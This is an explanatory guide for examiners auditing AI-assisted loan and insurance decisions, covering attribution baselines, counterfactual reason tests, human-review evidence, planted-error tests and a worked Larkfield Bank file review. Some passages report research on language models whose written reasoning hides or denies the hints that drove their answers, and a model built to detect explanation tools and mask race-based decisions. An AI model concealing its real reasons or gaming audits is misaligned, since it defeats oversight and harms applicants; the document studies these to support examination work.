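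A model with 32 inputs has more than four billion possible groups of inputs, so software usually estimates the result or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

### One refusal with two main reasons

Suppose a lender's score starts at 600, adds 1 point for every $1,000 of annual income and subtracts half a point for every percentage point of credit utilisation (the share of the applicant's card limit in use). The minimum is 620. An applicant with $30,000 in income and 80% utilisation scores 600 + 30 − 40 = 590, so the lender refuses the loan. The main reason for the refusal depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

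| | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with the average approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline income | $50,000 | $52,000 |
| Baseline utilisation | 50% | 20% |
| Baseline score | 625 | 642 |
| Contribution of income | −20 | −22 |
| Contribution of utilisation | −15 | −30 |
| Main reason | Income | Utilisation |

In this model the order makes no difference. Changing the average applicant's income first lowers the score from 625 to 605, and changing it second lowers the score from 610 to 590, a drop of 20 points either way. The order would matter if the lender took off another 10 points for having both an income below $40,000 and utilisation above 70%. The Shapley value would split that penalty equally, giving −25 for income and −20 for utilisation.

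Both columns are correct. The left one shows why this person scored lower than a typical applicant, and the right one shows how they differ from people who got a loan. The right column seems more useful to somebody who wants to apply again.

The CFPB commentary accepts comparisons with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the minimum. These two methods can also produce different main reasons for the same refusal. If the people who barely passed had an average income of $40,000 and an average utilisation of 36%, the contributions would be −10 for income and −22 for utilisation, making utilisation the main reason under the second method.

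A letter based on this model would probably list both factors whichever baseline the lender used. The choice matters more if a model has 32 inputs, because the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and the baseline may determine which four the letter lists. An examiner can't call either method false, but can check that the lender chose one in advance and used it for everyone. A lender that chose the baseline separately for each applicant could keep an embarrassing factor out of its letters.

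### When the methods disagree

Even with an agreed baseline, different attribution methods can give different reasons for the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022) compared six popular methods on data that included criminal records and German loans. The methods often differed on which inputs mattered most, in what order, and even whether an input had raised or lowered the score. Most of the 25 data scientists interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their own work and tended to resolve them with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

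Correlated inputs are one source of disagreement. To calculate v(S), the software must fill in values for the inputs outside S. It can take them from the baseline regardless of the other inputs, or it can choose values that usually occur with the applicant's values for the inputs in S. The second approach avoids unrealistic combinations, but it can give credit to an input the model never used. If a model scores only income, and an applicant's postcode predicts income perfectly, this approach assigns half of the effect to the postcode. A US lender that listed the postcode as a reason in its letter would break the rule that reasons must relate to factors it actually scored.

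A firm can also deliberately deceive these explanation tools, which work by feeding a model many artificially altered cases. These cases often look unlike real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built a model that detected such cases and classified them by a harmless input, while classifying real defendants entirely by race. The tools then usually reported the harmless input as the main factor.

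*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can fail to do better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in an input. That doesn't mean they usually do this badly. The paper also found that running the model again with changed inputs can answer such questions better, and an examiner can do this too.

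### What a language model writes about its own reasoning

A language model can give its reasons in plain English, which makes it look easier to examine than a credit model. For example, an insurer's model might recommend denying a claim for a burst pipe "because the policyholder did not maintain the plumbing". Researchers have tested whether explanations like this reflect what led the model to its answer.

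In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. They then took the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models gave other reasons for an answer they had taken from the hint.

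The problem looks smaller when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested models on pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, has probably invented at least one of the arguments. Such patterns appeared in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

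Two other experiments are closer to the decisions that examiners review. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen job applications that differed only in details suggesting race or sex. When the researchers added realistic information about the employer, interview rates were up to 12 percentage points higher for black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal this. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), by Arcuschin and colleagues, automated the search for unstated influences and included loan approvals among its tests. Their software proposed factors that might sway a model, created versions of each application with and without them, and flagged any factor that changed the decisions but the model rarely gave as a reason. It found influences nobody had been looking for, such as the formality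 of an applicant's writing.

Asking the model directly doesn't establish whether its stated reasons are the real ones. William Walden reported in 2026 that reasoning models may deny having used a hint even when experiments show that they did.

However, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment in August 2025 with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. The models almost always mentioned these hints. So written reasoning is more reliable when a model needs it to reach an answer, such as working out from several dates whether a policy was in force, than when the model makes a quick judgement, such as whether a claimant seems honest. The models in the 2025 experiments are also several generations old, so an examiner shouldn't apply the 25% to an insurer's current system. Some suppliers provide only a summary of a model's reasoning,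 which gives the examiner even less to check.

### The examiner's test

An examiner can test a stated reason by changing that factor, keeping everything else the same, and rerunning the decision. For the first applicant, the bank should first rerun the unchanged input to confirm that it still scores 612 points. It then replaces the short credit history with one of average length, and the score rises to 615, which is still a refusal. Next, it restores the original credit history and changes the income to $3,100, and the score rises to 642, which is an approval. Only the change in income reversed the refusal, so income was a principal reason and the letter left it out.

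The examiner should choose the new values before seeing any results. A large enough change to almost any input will reverse a decision, so a bank that wants to defend its letter could try longer and longer credit histories until one worked. The average for approved applicants is a reasonable choice, as is the true value where the original was wrong.

Testing a language model takes many runs, because its answer can vary even when the input doesn't. Suppose the insurer's model recommends denying the burst-pipe claim in 90 of 100 runs. The examiner adds a plumber's report that shows yearly maintenance, and the model still recommends denial in 88 runs, so poor maintenance evidently didn't drive the recommendation. The examiner then restores the original file and changes only the policy's start date, from last month to five years ago. If denials fall to 15, the model was mainly reacting to the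 age of the policy. The insurer may have caused this by telling the model in its prompt to be wary of claims on new policies.

The examiner should also make a few changes that ought to have no effect, such as rewording a sentence or moving a document to the end of the file. If these changes also reduce denials from 90 to 20, the model is unstable, and the fall to 15 is weak evidence that the policy's age affected the decisions.

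### Where the test misleads

If two factors would each have been enough for a refusal, changing only one does not change the decision. The applicant who scored 590 would have scored 610 with an average income and 605 with an average utilisation, and the lender would have refused the loan both times. With both changes, the applicant would have scored 625 and passed. An examiner who changed one factor at a time and looked only at the decision might conclude that neither reason was real. Examiners should therefore record the change in the score as well as the decision, and test combinations of the main factors.

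Correlated inputs can make the test unrealistic. Suppose the first applicant pays $650 a month towards her debts, and the model also uses this payment as a share of her income. At an income of $1,300 the share is 50%, and at $3,100 it is 21%. An examiner who changes the income but leaves the share at 50% has described a person who can't exist, and will underestimate the effect of the error. The examiner can avoid this by changing the raw figure and letting the bank's software recalculate everything that depends on it.

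Inputs that are related in real life but not by a formula are harder to deal with. People with higher incomes tend to have lower utilisation, so an examiner who raises only the income may create a combination that was rare in the training data, and the model's score may then be unreliable. The examiner can check how the model scored real applicants who resemble the altered case. Correlation can also hide a forbidden ground, as when years of part-time work stand in for an applicant's sex. To detect that, an examiner needs to compare results for many applicants, as New York's regulator did with the Apple Card.

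The test also covers only the AI system. If a loan officer refused an applicant whom the model would have approved, the real reasons are the officer's, and the examiner has to start from the officer's notes. The test requires a model that still runs, so firms have good reason to test a sample of their letters soon after sending them.

### Simpler models or better explanations

A firm could avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin pointed out that a separate explanation can't match a complex model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the explanation is right for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the rest, and nobody can tell from the explanation which ones.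 Rudin also argued that complex models are often no more accurate than readable ones when the data consist of a limited number of meaningful fields, such as income and missed payments.

The evidence on credit is less favourable to simple models. Lessmann and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods on eight sets of loan data and found that several complex ones beat logistic regression, the traditional basis for scorecards. The gains in such comparisons tend to be small, but half a percentage point in 40,000 loan decisions is 200 decisions. A bank that uses a simpler model can write clearer letters, but it would wrongly refuse loans to some of the applicants in those 200 cases.

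Even for a model as simple as the two-input score, the main reason depended on the baseline. But with a simple model, the examiner can see where this ambiguity comes from and settle it with arithmetic. For a loan decision based on a few dozen fields, it therefore seems reasonable to expect the bank to show how much more accurate its complex model is than a simpler one, and to use the simpler one if the difference is negligible.

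No scorecard can read ninety pages of medical records, but an insurer can still divide the work. A language model extracts facts, such as the date of an operation, and a written rule decides whether the policy covers the operation. The stated reason then comes from the rule, and an adjuster can compare each fact with the page it came from. This works well for dates and amounts. But if the model has to report whether a treatment was "medically necessary", it is making the most important judgement itself, and the examiner should test that answer the same way as a recommendation to deny the claim.

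## Finding the responsible person and testing whether the review was real

The first applicant's file names the loan officer who confirmed the refusal on 3 March. The officer could not approve an applicant with a score below 620, had not chosen that minimum, and had no say in how many files the bank expected its officers to finish that day. The examiner also needs to know who at the bank made those choices.

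### Why a file needs two names

The reviewer is responsible for one case, while the accountable owner is responsible for the system and how the firm uses it. The reviewer should be able to tell the examiner whether anyone compared the $1,300 with the payslip. The accountable owner, perhaps the head of consumer lending, should be able to explain why officers couldn't make exceptions below 620.

If the file gives only the officer's name, the bank can blame an employee for a rule the employee couldn't change. If it gives only the owner's name, the examiner has nobody to ask about the case, because a manager in charge of 40,000 decisions a year won't remember this one.

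The records also need to show when each named person held the role, because somebody who took over consumer lending in June knows about a March decision only from the files. The NAIC draft asks which role maintains an insurer's AI programme and how the insurer assigns responsibility, so an examiner reviewing a particular denial has to find out who held that role on the day. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft of its sound practices suggests that firms document the staff responsible for each stage of a system's life. It also suggests that people who didn't help build the system monitor it after launch.

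In the UK, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires financial firms to assign major responsibilities to named senior managers. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises firms to align this accountability with their data protection duties, including human review. Otherwise, the manager who answers to the financial regulator for lending may have no control over the reviews that the data protection regulator asks about.

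The person responsible for a system can be personally liable for it even if other people built it. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB bank, £81,620. TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018 had locked many customers out of their accounts, and the regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier properly. The case didn't involve AI, but a bank that rents an AI model relies on a supplier in a similar way.

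The person named as a system's owner on an organisation chart may be responsible in name only. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a standard called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. An examiner can check this by asking the owner what the system does badly, when they last restricted its use, and what would make them switch it off.

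### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must then protect the person's interests, usually by letting them request human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

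*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on the British public sector from the London Office of Technology and Innovation, explains that human review has two legal functions. It determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and a firm may also have a duty to provide it. If the loan officer really considers an application before the bank refuses it, Article 22 doesn't apply. If the software refuses it alone, an officer may have to reconsider it when the applicant asks. A firm therefore has a reason to claim that a person was involved, even if that person did little.

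The SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21) makes such claims harder to defend. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, gave a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline and argued that it had made no decision about her, because its customers decided what to do with the scores it supplied.

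The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court held that when a lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, calculating the score is itself the automated decision. Otherwise the applicant could not have found out how the score was calculated, because the bank didn't know and SCHUFA would not have had to say.

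For an examiner, this makes what usually happens after a low score legally relevant. If a bank's officers confirmed all 4,000 refusals that a model recommended last year, the bank will struggle to show that the officers made those decisions. But the judgment sets no percentage, and officers may agree with a model because it is right.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly concerns the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

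These rules will cover credit scoring from December 2027, but they don't require a person to approve every loan. Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A lender could probably comply by having trained staff watch the system and intervene when something looks wrong. So it may satisfy Article 14 and still have made a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

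### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Act also lets firms automate significant decisions more freely, with tighter restrictions for sensitive information such as health records. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

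The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, published draft guidance on the new test in March. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved has to review the decision before the firm applies it, while the review can still affect the outcome. The person should have real influence over the outcome, the authority to change it, enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and the relevant facts of the case. Helping to design the system doesn't count as human involvement, and neither does spot-checking, because no human was involved in the unchecked decisions. Firms should record how the person took part.

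The loan officer would fail this test on authority alone, but other cases are harder to recognise. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the regulator asked about their recruitment software thought it only supported their decisions, but the evidence suggested that many decisions were solely automated. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every application, but reads the green ones carefully and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The green applicants therefore get a human decision, while the rejections of red applicants are automated even though the manager clicks to confirm them.

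An examiner who opens only successful applications, or lets the firm choose the examples, would miss this difference. The ICO says employers can lawfully either give every applicant a meaningful review or admit that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards for automated decisions. The second option seems more honest than a review that nobody has time to do, and rejected applicants at least learn that they can ask for a human.

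The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). It will inform a statutory code, which courts must take into account where relevant.

### Clinicians and coverage denials

American health coverage rules are more specific about who must review a denial. Before a private Medicare insurer denies a treatment as medically unnecessary, a physician or another suitable professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the case. The decision must reflect the patient's own circumstances. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services told these insurers that software may assist with coverage decisions, but that a tool would not comply if it relied on a larger data set instead of the patient's history, clinical notes and doctor's recommendations.

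California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers many of the state's other health insurers. It prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may decide that a treatment isn't necessary. The tools must also be open to state inspectors for audits and compliance reviews, so an examiner may inspect the software as well as the file.

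Neither set of rules says how long a review must take, and a case from before SB 1120 shows how short one can be. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures the company accepted for it. Cigna's doctors then signed off on denying the mismatched claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 denials took around ten seconds.

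Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it helped doctors get paid faster, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews happened after treatment. Patients could still receive the bill. Cigna's best argument may be that a computer can compare a claim with a list as accurately as a doctor, in which case many of the denials may have followed the list correctly. But the doctors' signatures implied that somebody had made a medical judgement about the patient, which requires more than comparing codes for 1.2 seconds.

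A congressional committee asked Cigna for records in May 2023, and patients sued in California that July. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the lawsuit continue and dismissed other claims. Meanwhile, several states have passed laws on the subject. Arizona's, which took effect in mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

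### Evidence that somebody reviewed the case

No single record proves that a review was real, so an examiner has to compare several.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Log of documents opened | The reviewer had access to more than the AI output | An open document may go unread |
| Time spent on the file | Whether there was time to read it | A file can stay open over lunch |
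| Permissions in the software | The reviewer could change the result | A manager may discourage it |
| Notes | Which facts the reviewer considered | Staff can paste the same sentence into every file |
| Changed results | The reviewer sometimes disagreed | They don't reveal the errors that the reviewer missed |

The log also has to show whether the reviewer saw the same information as the system.

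Review times are most useful for showing that a real review didn't happen. If three claims adjusters together confirm 1,800 denials a day and each has six hours for this work, they average 36 seconds per denial. An AI-written summary of 300 words takes more than a minute to read at a normal speed, so the adjusters can't have read most of the summaries, let alone the medical records. The examiner can calculate this from just staff numbers and the daily total. If the average looks reasonable, the examiner should also check individual times, because an adjuster who spends ten minutes on each approval and four seconds on each denial could still have a reasonable average.

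To test authority, the examiner can ask a reviewer to open a copy of a case and reverse the result. If the software requires a supervisor's code, the supervisor may be the real reviewer. The examiner can also ask what happens to staff who often disagree with the software. STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth that managed rehabilitation care for Medicare patients, set its staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length its software predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool didn't make coverage decisions, but employees held to that target have little freedom to reject the prediction.

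The Financial Stability Board's draft requires that staff have an incentive, as well as the ability and authority, for their oversight to be meaningful. It suggests rewarding them for the quality of their oversight decisions. An insurer that pays adjusters by the number of files they close does roughly the opposite.

Notes are the easiest evidence to produce afterwards or in bulk. An examiner learns almost nothing from "Reviewed and agreed" on 900 files. A note that includes a fact missing from the AI output, such as the date on a plumber's invoice, is much better evidence because the reviewer must have found it somewhere else. The examiner should also ask whether a language model drafts the notes, since it could produce 900 convincing ones in a few minutes.

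### What an override rate can't show

Firms often present their override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change, as proof that the reviewers are independent. Suppose two teams each review 10,000 outputs and correctly override 100 of them.

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors the AI made | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of errors caught | 100% | 10% |
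| Errors that got through | 0 | 900 |

When every override is correct, the override rate is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch. That is 1% × 100% for the first team and 10% × 10% for the second. Both equal 1%, so the firm can't work out the AI's error rate or the share of errors caught from the override rate alone.

Trends have the same weakness. If a bank's override rate falls from 3% to 1% over a year, the model may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking. Real overrides can also be wrong, so a high rate may come from careful reviewers, a poor model or people who distrust computers.

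The Financial Stability Board's draft treats unusual patterns as a reason to investigate, whether staff approve everything an AI agent recommends or override it so often that something must be wrong with the agent. This is sensible as long as the firm doesn't make the override rate a target. If a bank required officers to override at least 2% of refusals, they could comply by approving a few applicants at random.

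One way to tell the two teams apart is to check the outputs they accepted. Each team accepted 9,900, and about 9% of the second team's were wrong. If another reviewer checked a random 59 of the outputs the second team accepted, without seeing the first decision, they would have less than a 1% chance of finding no errors. This check works better for insurance claims than for refused loans, where the right answer usually stays unknown.

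### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A firm can avoid that problem by creating errors itself, since it then knows the right answers. For example, the bank could copy 1,000 closed files and replace the AI's recommendation with a wrong one in 50 of them. Both teams would review the copies. The first team should catch nearly all 50 errors and the second about five.

The size of the test limits what the results can prove. A team that catches all 50 errors has shown, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 94% of such errors, while a team that catches five probably catches between 3% and 22%. These ranges are wide, but they are far apart.

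The bank should also count how often the reviewer overrides a correct recommendation. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 50 errors but also overturn 950 correct results.

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched pictures for a particular type of object. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the bank's test, one file in 20 contains an error, which is five times the rate in the first team's real work. The team may therefore catch a larger share of errors in the test than it normally does. Spreading the planted cases over several weeks of ordinary work would give a fairer result.

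Airports already run similar tests. Software inserts pictures of guns and knives into X-ray images of real luggage, and screeners learn that the weapon wasn't there only after they respond or fail to. They know their employer runs these tests, but not which bags are involved. A bank could also tell its staff that it runs tests without saying which cases are involved, which would make the tests less deceptive and might keep people alert.

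Planted cases must not affect real customers. The bank should use invented applicants or copies of closed files, and its software should block any letter, payment or report to a credit bureau that results from them. If the bank put a wrong recommendation about a real applicant in the live queue and the officer missed it, the test would harm that applicant.

The planted errors should also resemble the ones the system makes, such as an income with two digits swapped, a summary that omits the word "benign", or an answer based on the wrong passage of a policy. Fifty misspelled names would be too easy to catch. A team might catch every wrong income and miss every omission, so the firm should report the results for each type of error separately, although ten examples of each would give only a rough indication of how often the team catches that type.

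The bank in the refused loan doesn't need to test 50 files to learn that officers can't override a score below 620, because one attempt would show it. In other cases, a poor result may reflect the owner's choices about staffing, training or screen design, which punishing the reviewers wouldn't fix. A good result is only indirect evidence about a particular case. An officer who catches 48 of 50 planted errors in June is more likely to have reviewed a file carefully in March, but the test doesn't prove it.

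### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers also use planted errors to measure automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the usual distinction between errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. An adjuster makes the first kind by denying a valid claim on the software's advice, and a compliance officer makes the second by overlooking a suspicious payment because the AI summary left it out.

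Some of the largest effects come from medicine. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms while seeing grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

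A 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues more closely resembles how insurers use language models. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on AI worked through six written cases. Half could consult correct suggestions from a language model, while the other half could consult suggestions that were deliberately wrong in three cases. The doctors with flawed suggestions scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, even though their training had warned them that such models make mistakes.

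Other experiments found smaller effects. In a 2024 experiment by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and later with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct first answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants dropped their first answer to follow wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time in one group and 3.9% in the other. That experiment covered only errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, and didn't measure how often they miss something the AI fails to flag.

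The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable opinion of AI. An insurer creates the same kind of extra work if its software approves a denial with one click but requires a written justification for an override. An examiner can check for this by watching a reviewer do both.

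Research doesn't clearly show that giving reviewers more time is enough. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, and the answer may depend on the task. So although an examiner can conclude that nobody reviewed a case if it was approved in 1.2 seconds, spending ten minutes on it doesn't prove that the reviewer did it well.

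None of these figures applies directly to a bank, so a firm needs to measure its own reviewers. Experiments use many more wrong suggestions than a decent system makes, and the participants' decisions don't affect their jobs or anyone's mortgage. People also don't always follow the machine, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues found with university admissions officers.

Firms can reduce the bias by asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer. This loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save, so it suits a sample of cases or the most serious ones. Explanations are less reliable. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can make people rely on the machine even more, but that they help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task. A confident paragraph justifying a denial may just persuade the adjuster, but a picture of the payslip next to the $1,300 would let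 the loan officer see the mistake in seconds.

### The dispute over the human in the loop

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person approves each output before it takes effect. In February 2026, industry participants told the Bank of England that this approach was breaking down as firms used more AI, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board also questioned it in May. They considered checking outputs one by one inadequate and thought it more important that firms keep responsibility for the whole process.

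AI agents make human review harder. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) explains that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps on one task, which makes it impractical for a person to watch in real time. Agents are also increasingly able to act. Imsirovic of AM Best told the NAIC working group about a review of more than 177,000 agent tools by the UK's AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. Over 16 months, tools that change something in another system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers through which agents can make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

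Critics outside the regulators argue that a human in the loop can be worse than useless. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the employee absorbs the blame and protects the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had reportedly been watching a television show on a phone, so the charge wasn't baseless. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine for hours in case it failed, which people are known to do badly.

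Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems. Green would instead require an agency to show, before using a system, that the system is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works.

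Defenders of human review have several good replies. Reviewers can miss many errors and still catch some, and even the second team in the example above stopped 100 wrong results. A person can also consider facts that the system never received. Reviewing cases lets staff notice when a system starts to go wrong, and a firm that removes its reviewers may lose the people who know how to do the work without the system. The law also requires a person to make some decisions. In California, for example, an insurer can't replace a clinician's decision with better monitoring.

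The executives' position also has a weakness. If everyone is responsible for the whole process and nobody is responsible for individual cases, the first applicant may again have no one who can look at her payslip. The two sides probably disagree less than they seem to, since a firm can keep a named owner for the process and still have people review the cases where review helps. The evidence does count against the claim that an employee's approval makes an output safe when nobody has tested whether that employee catches errors.

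### Alternatives to approving every output

The Financial Stability Board's draft lists several forms of oversight that firms can combine, and each leaves different evidence for an examiner.

| Arrangement | Example | What the examiner can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every decision | Denials of health insurance claims | Times, notes and results of planted-error tests |
| A person intervenes in exceptional cases | A chatbot passes a frustrated customer to an employee | The rule for passing cases on, and a sample of those it left alone |
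| The firm limits what the system may do | An agent can pay up to $500 without approval | Who set the limit, and what the agent did when it reached it |
| A person can stop the system | Staff switch off a trading algorithm | The date and result of the last practice run |
| The customer can appeal | An applicant contests a refusal | How many people appealed, who decided and what changed |

The Board's final guidance, published in October 2026, recommends clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, the Board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", noting that agents don't reason like humans. The change was also sensible for accountability, because an examiner can't question or fine an AI agent.

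Review triggers depend on the system flagging its own doubtful cases. An agent that is confidently wrong won't flag its mistake, so an examiner should sample the cases that never triggered a review. The first applicant's wrong but plausible income would probably not have triggered one.

Appeals catch some of the errors that triggers miss, because the customer often knows something that the firm doesn't, but few people appeal. According to the health policy organisation KFF, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the treatment requests that private Medicare insurers denied in 2023, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 82% of the denials they reconsidered. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 82% rate can't be applied to all denials. The figures still give an examiner good reason to review some of the decisions that nobody appealed.

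## A complete file review, from request to findings

The following case is invented. In April 2026, Larkfield Bank, a US national bank with $6 billion in assets, refused a woman a $12,000 personal loan. She complained in June, and an examiner selected her file in September.

Larkfield uses a scoring model to rate each applicant. The bank refuses anyone below 600, approves anyone at 660 or above, and sends the rest to an underwriter. For those middle cases, a language model summarises the documents the applicant uploaded. The underwriter then decides, and normally refuses if debt payments, including the new loan, would take more than 35% of the applicant's income.

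### The request letter

The examiner gives the bank five working days to send eight items:

1. The application and uploaded documents in their original form, and the text that reached each system.
2. The credit report as the bank received it, with the time.
3. The version of every model, prompt, rule and threshold that applied on 14 April, with approvals and test results.
4. Every output for this application, including failed and repeated runs.
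5. The underwriter's notes, permissions and log of documents opened.
6. The refusal letter, and the record of how the bank chose the reasons in it.
7. The names of the underwriter and the accountable owner on that date.
8. Any change or deletion in the file since then.

The wording of the request affects what the bank sends. If the examiner asked only for "the applicant's credit report", Larkfield could send the current one. If the examiner asked for "all documents about AI", the bank might send thousands of pages of policy and nothing about this loan. In the letter, the examiner also tells the bank to label anything it creates in response, since a timeline that staff write in September isn't a record from April.

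### The records from 14 April

Larkfield replies on the third day. These are the main entries.

| Time | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Application | $12,000 over three years, income of $3,500 a month, 26 pages of documents |
| 10:03 | Credit report | Lists a car loan at $410 a month, last updated on 31 March |
| 10:03 | Scoring model 3.2, rule set 58 | Score 648, sent to an underwriter |
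| 10:04 | Text software 2.4 | Passes 20 of the 26 pages to the language model |
| 10:04 | Language model (dated version), prompt 14 | A 240-word summary that lists the car loan as current |
| 11:47 | Underwriter's log | Opens the summary |
| 11:50 | Underwriter's decision | Refuses, because debt payments would be 35.7% of income |
| 11:52 | Letter program 9 | "Excessive obligations in relation to income" |

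The credit bureau's own copy of the report matches Larkfield's. The release log shows that rule set 58 was tested and approved in February and took effect on 2 March. The examiner concludes that the bank has established what each system received and which configuration was in force.

The table also shows that the language model never received the last six pages. Page 23 is a letter from the car lender, dated 2 April, confirming that the applicant had paid off the loan. The credit report was too old to show this. Her monthly debt payments would have been $1,250, or 35.7% of her income, with the car loan and $840, or 24%, without it.

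### The replay and the reasons test

The scoring model gives 648 again. The examiner then has the bank run the language model 20 times on the stored 20 pages. The wording varies a little, but every summary lists the car loan as current. When the bank supplies all 26 pages, 19 of 20 summaries list it as paid off. The examiner concludes that the page limit caused the error, and that the model might occasionally have missed the letter even with all the pages.

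To test the stated reason, the examiner removes only the car loan from the file. The score rises to 655, which would still have sent her to an underwriter, but her debt payments now fall well within the limit. The bank gives the corrected file to a second underwriter, who doesn't know the original result and approves the loan. This doesn't prove that the first underwriter would have done the same, but the examiner can reasonably conclude that her debts were the real reason for the refusal and that the bank had the wrong figure for them.

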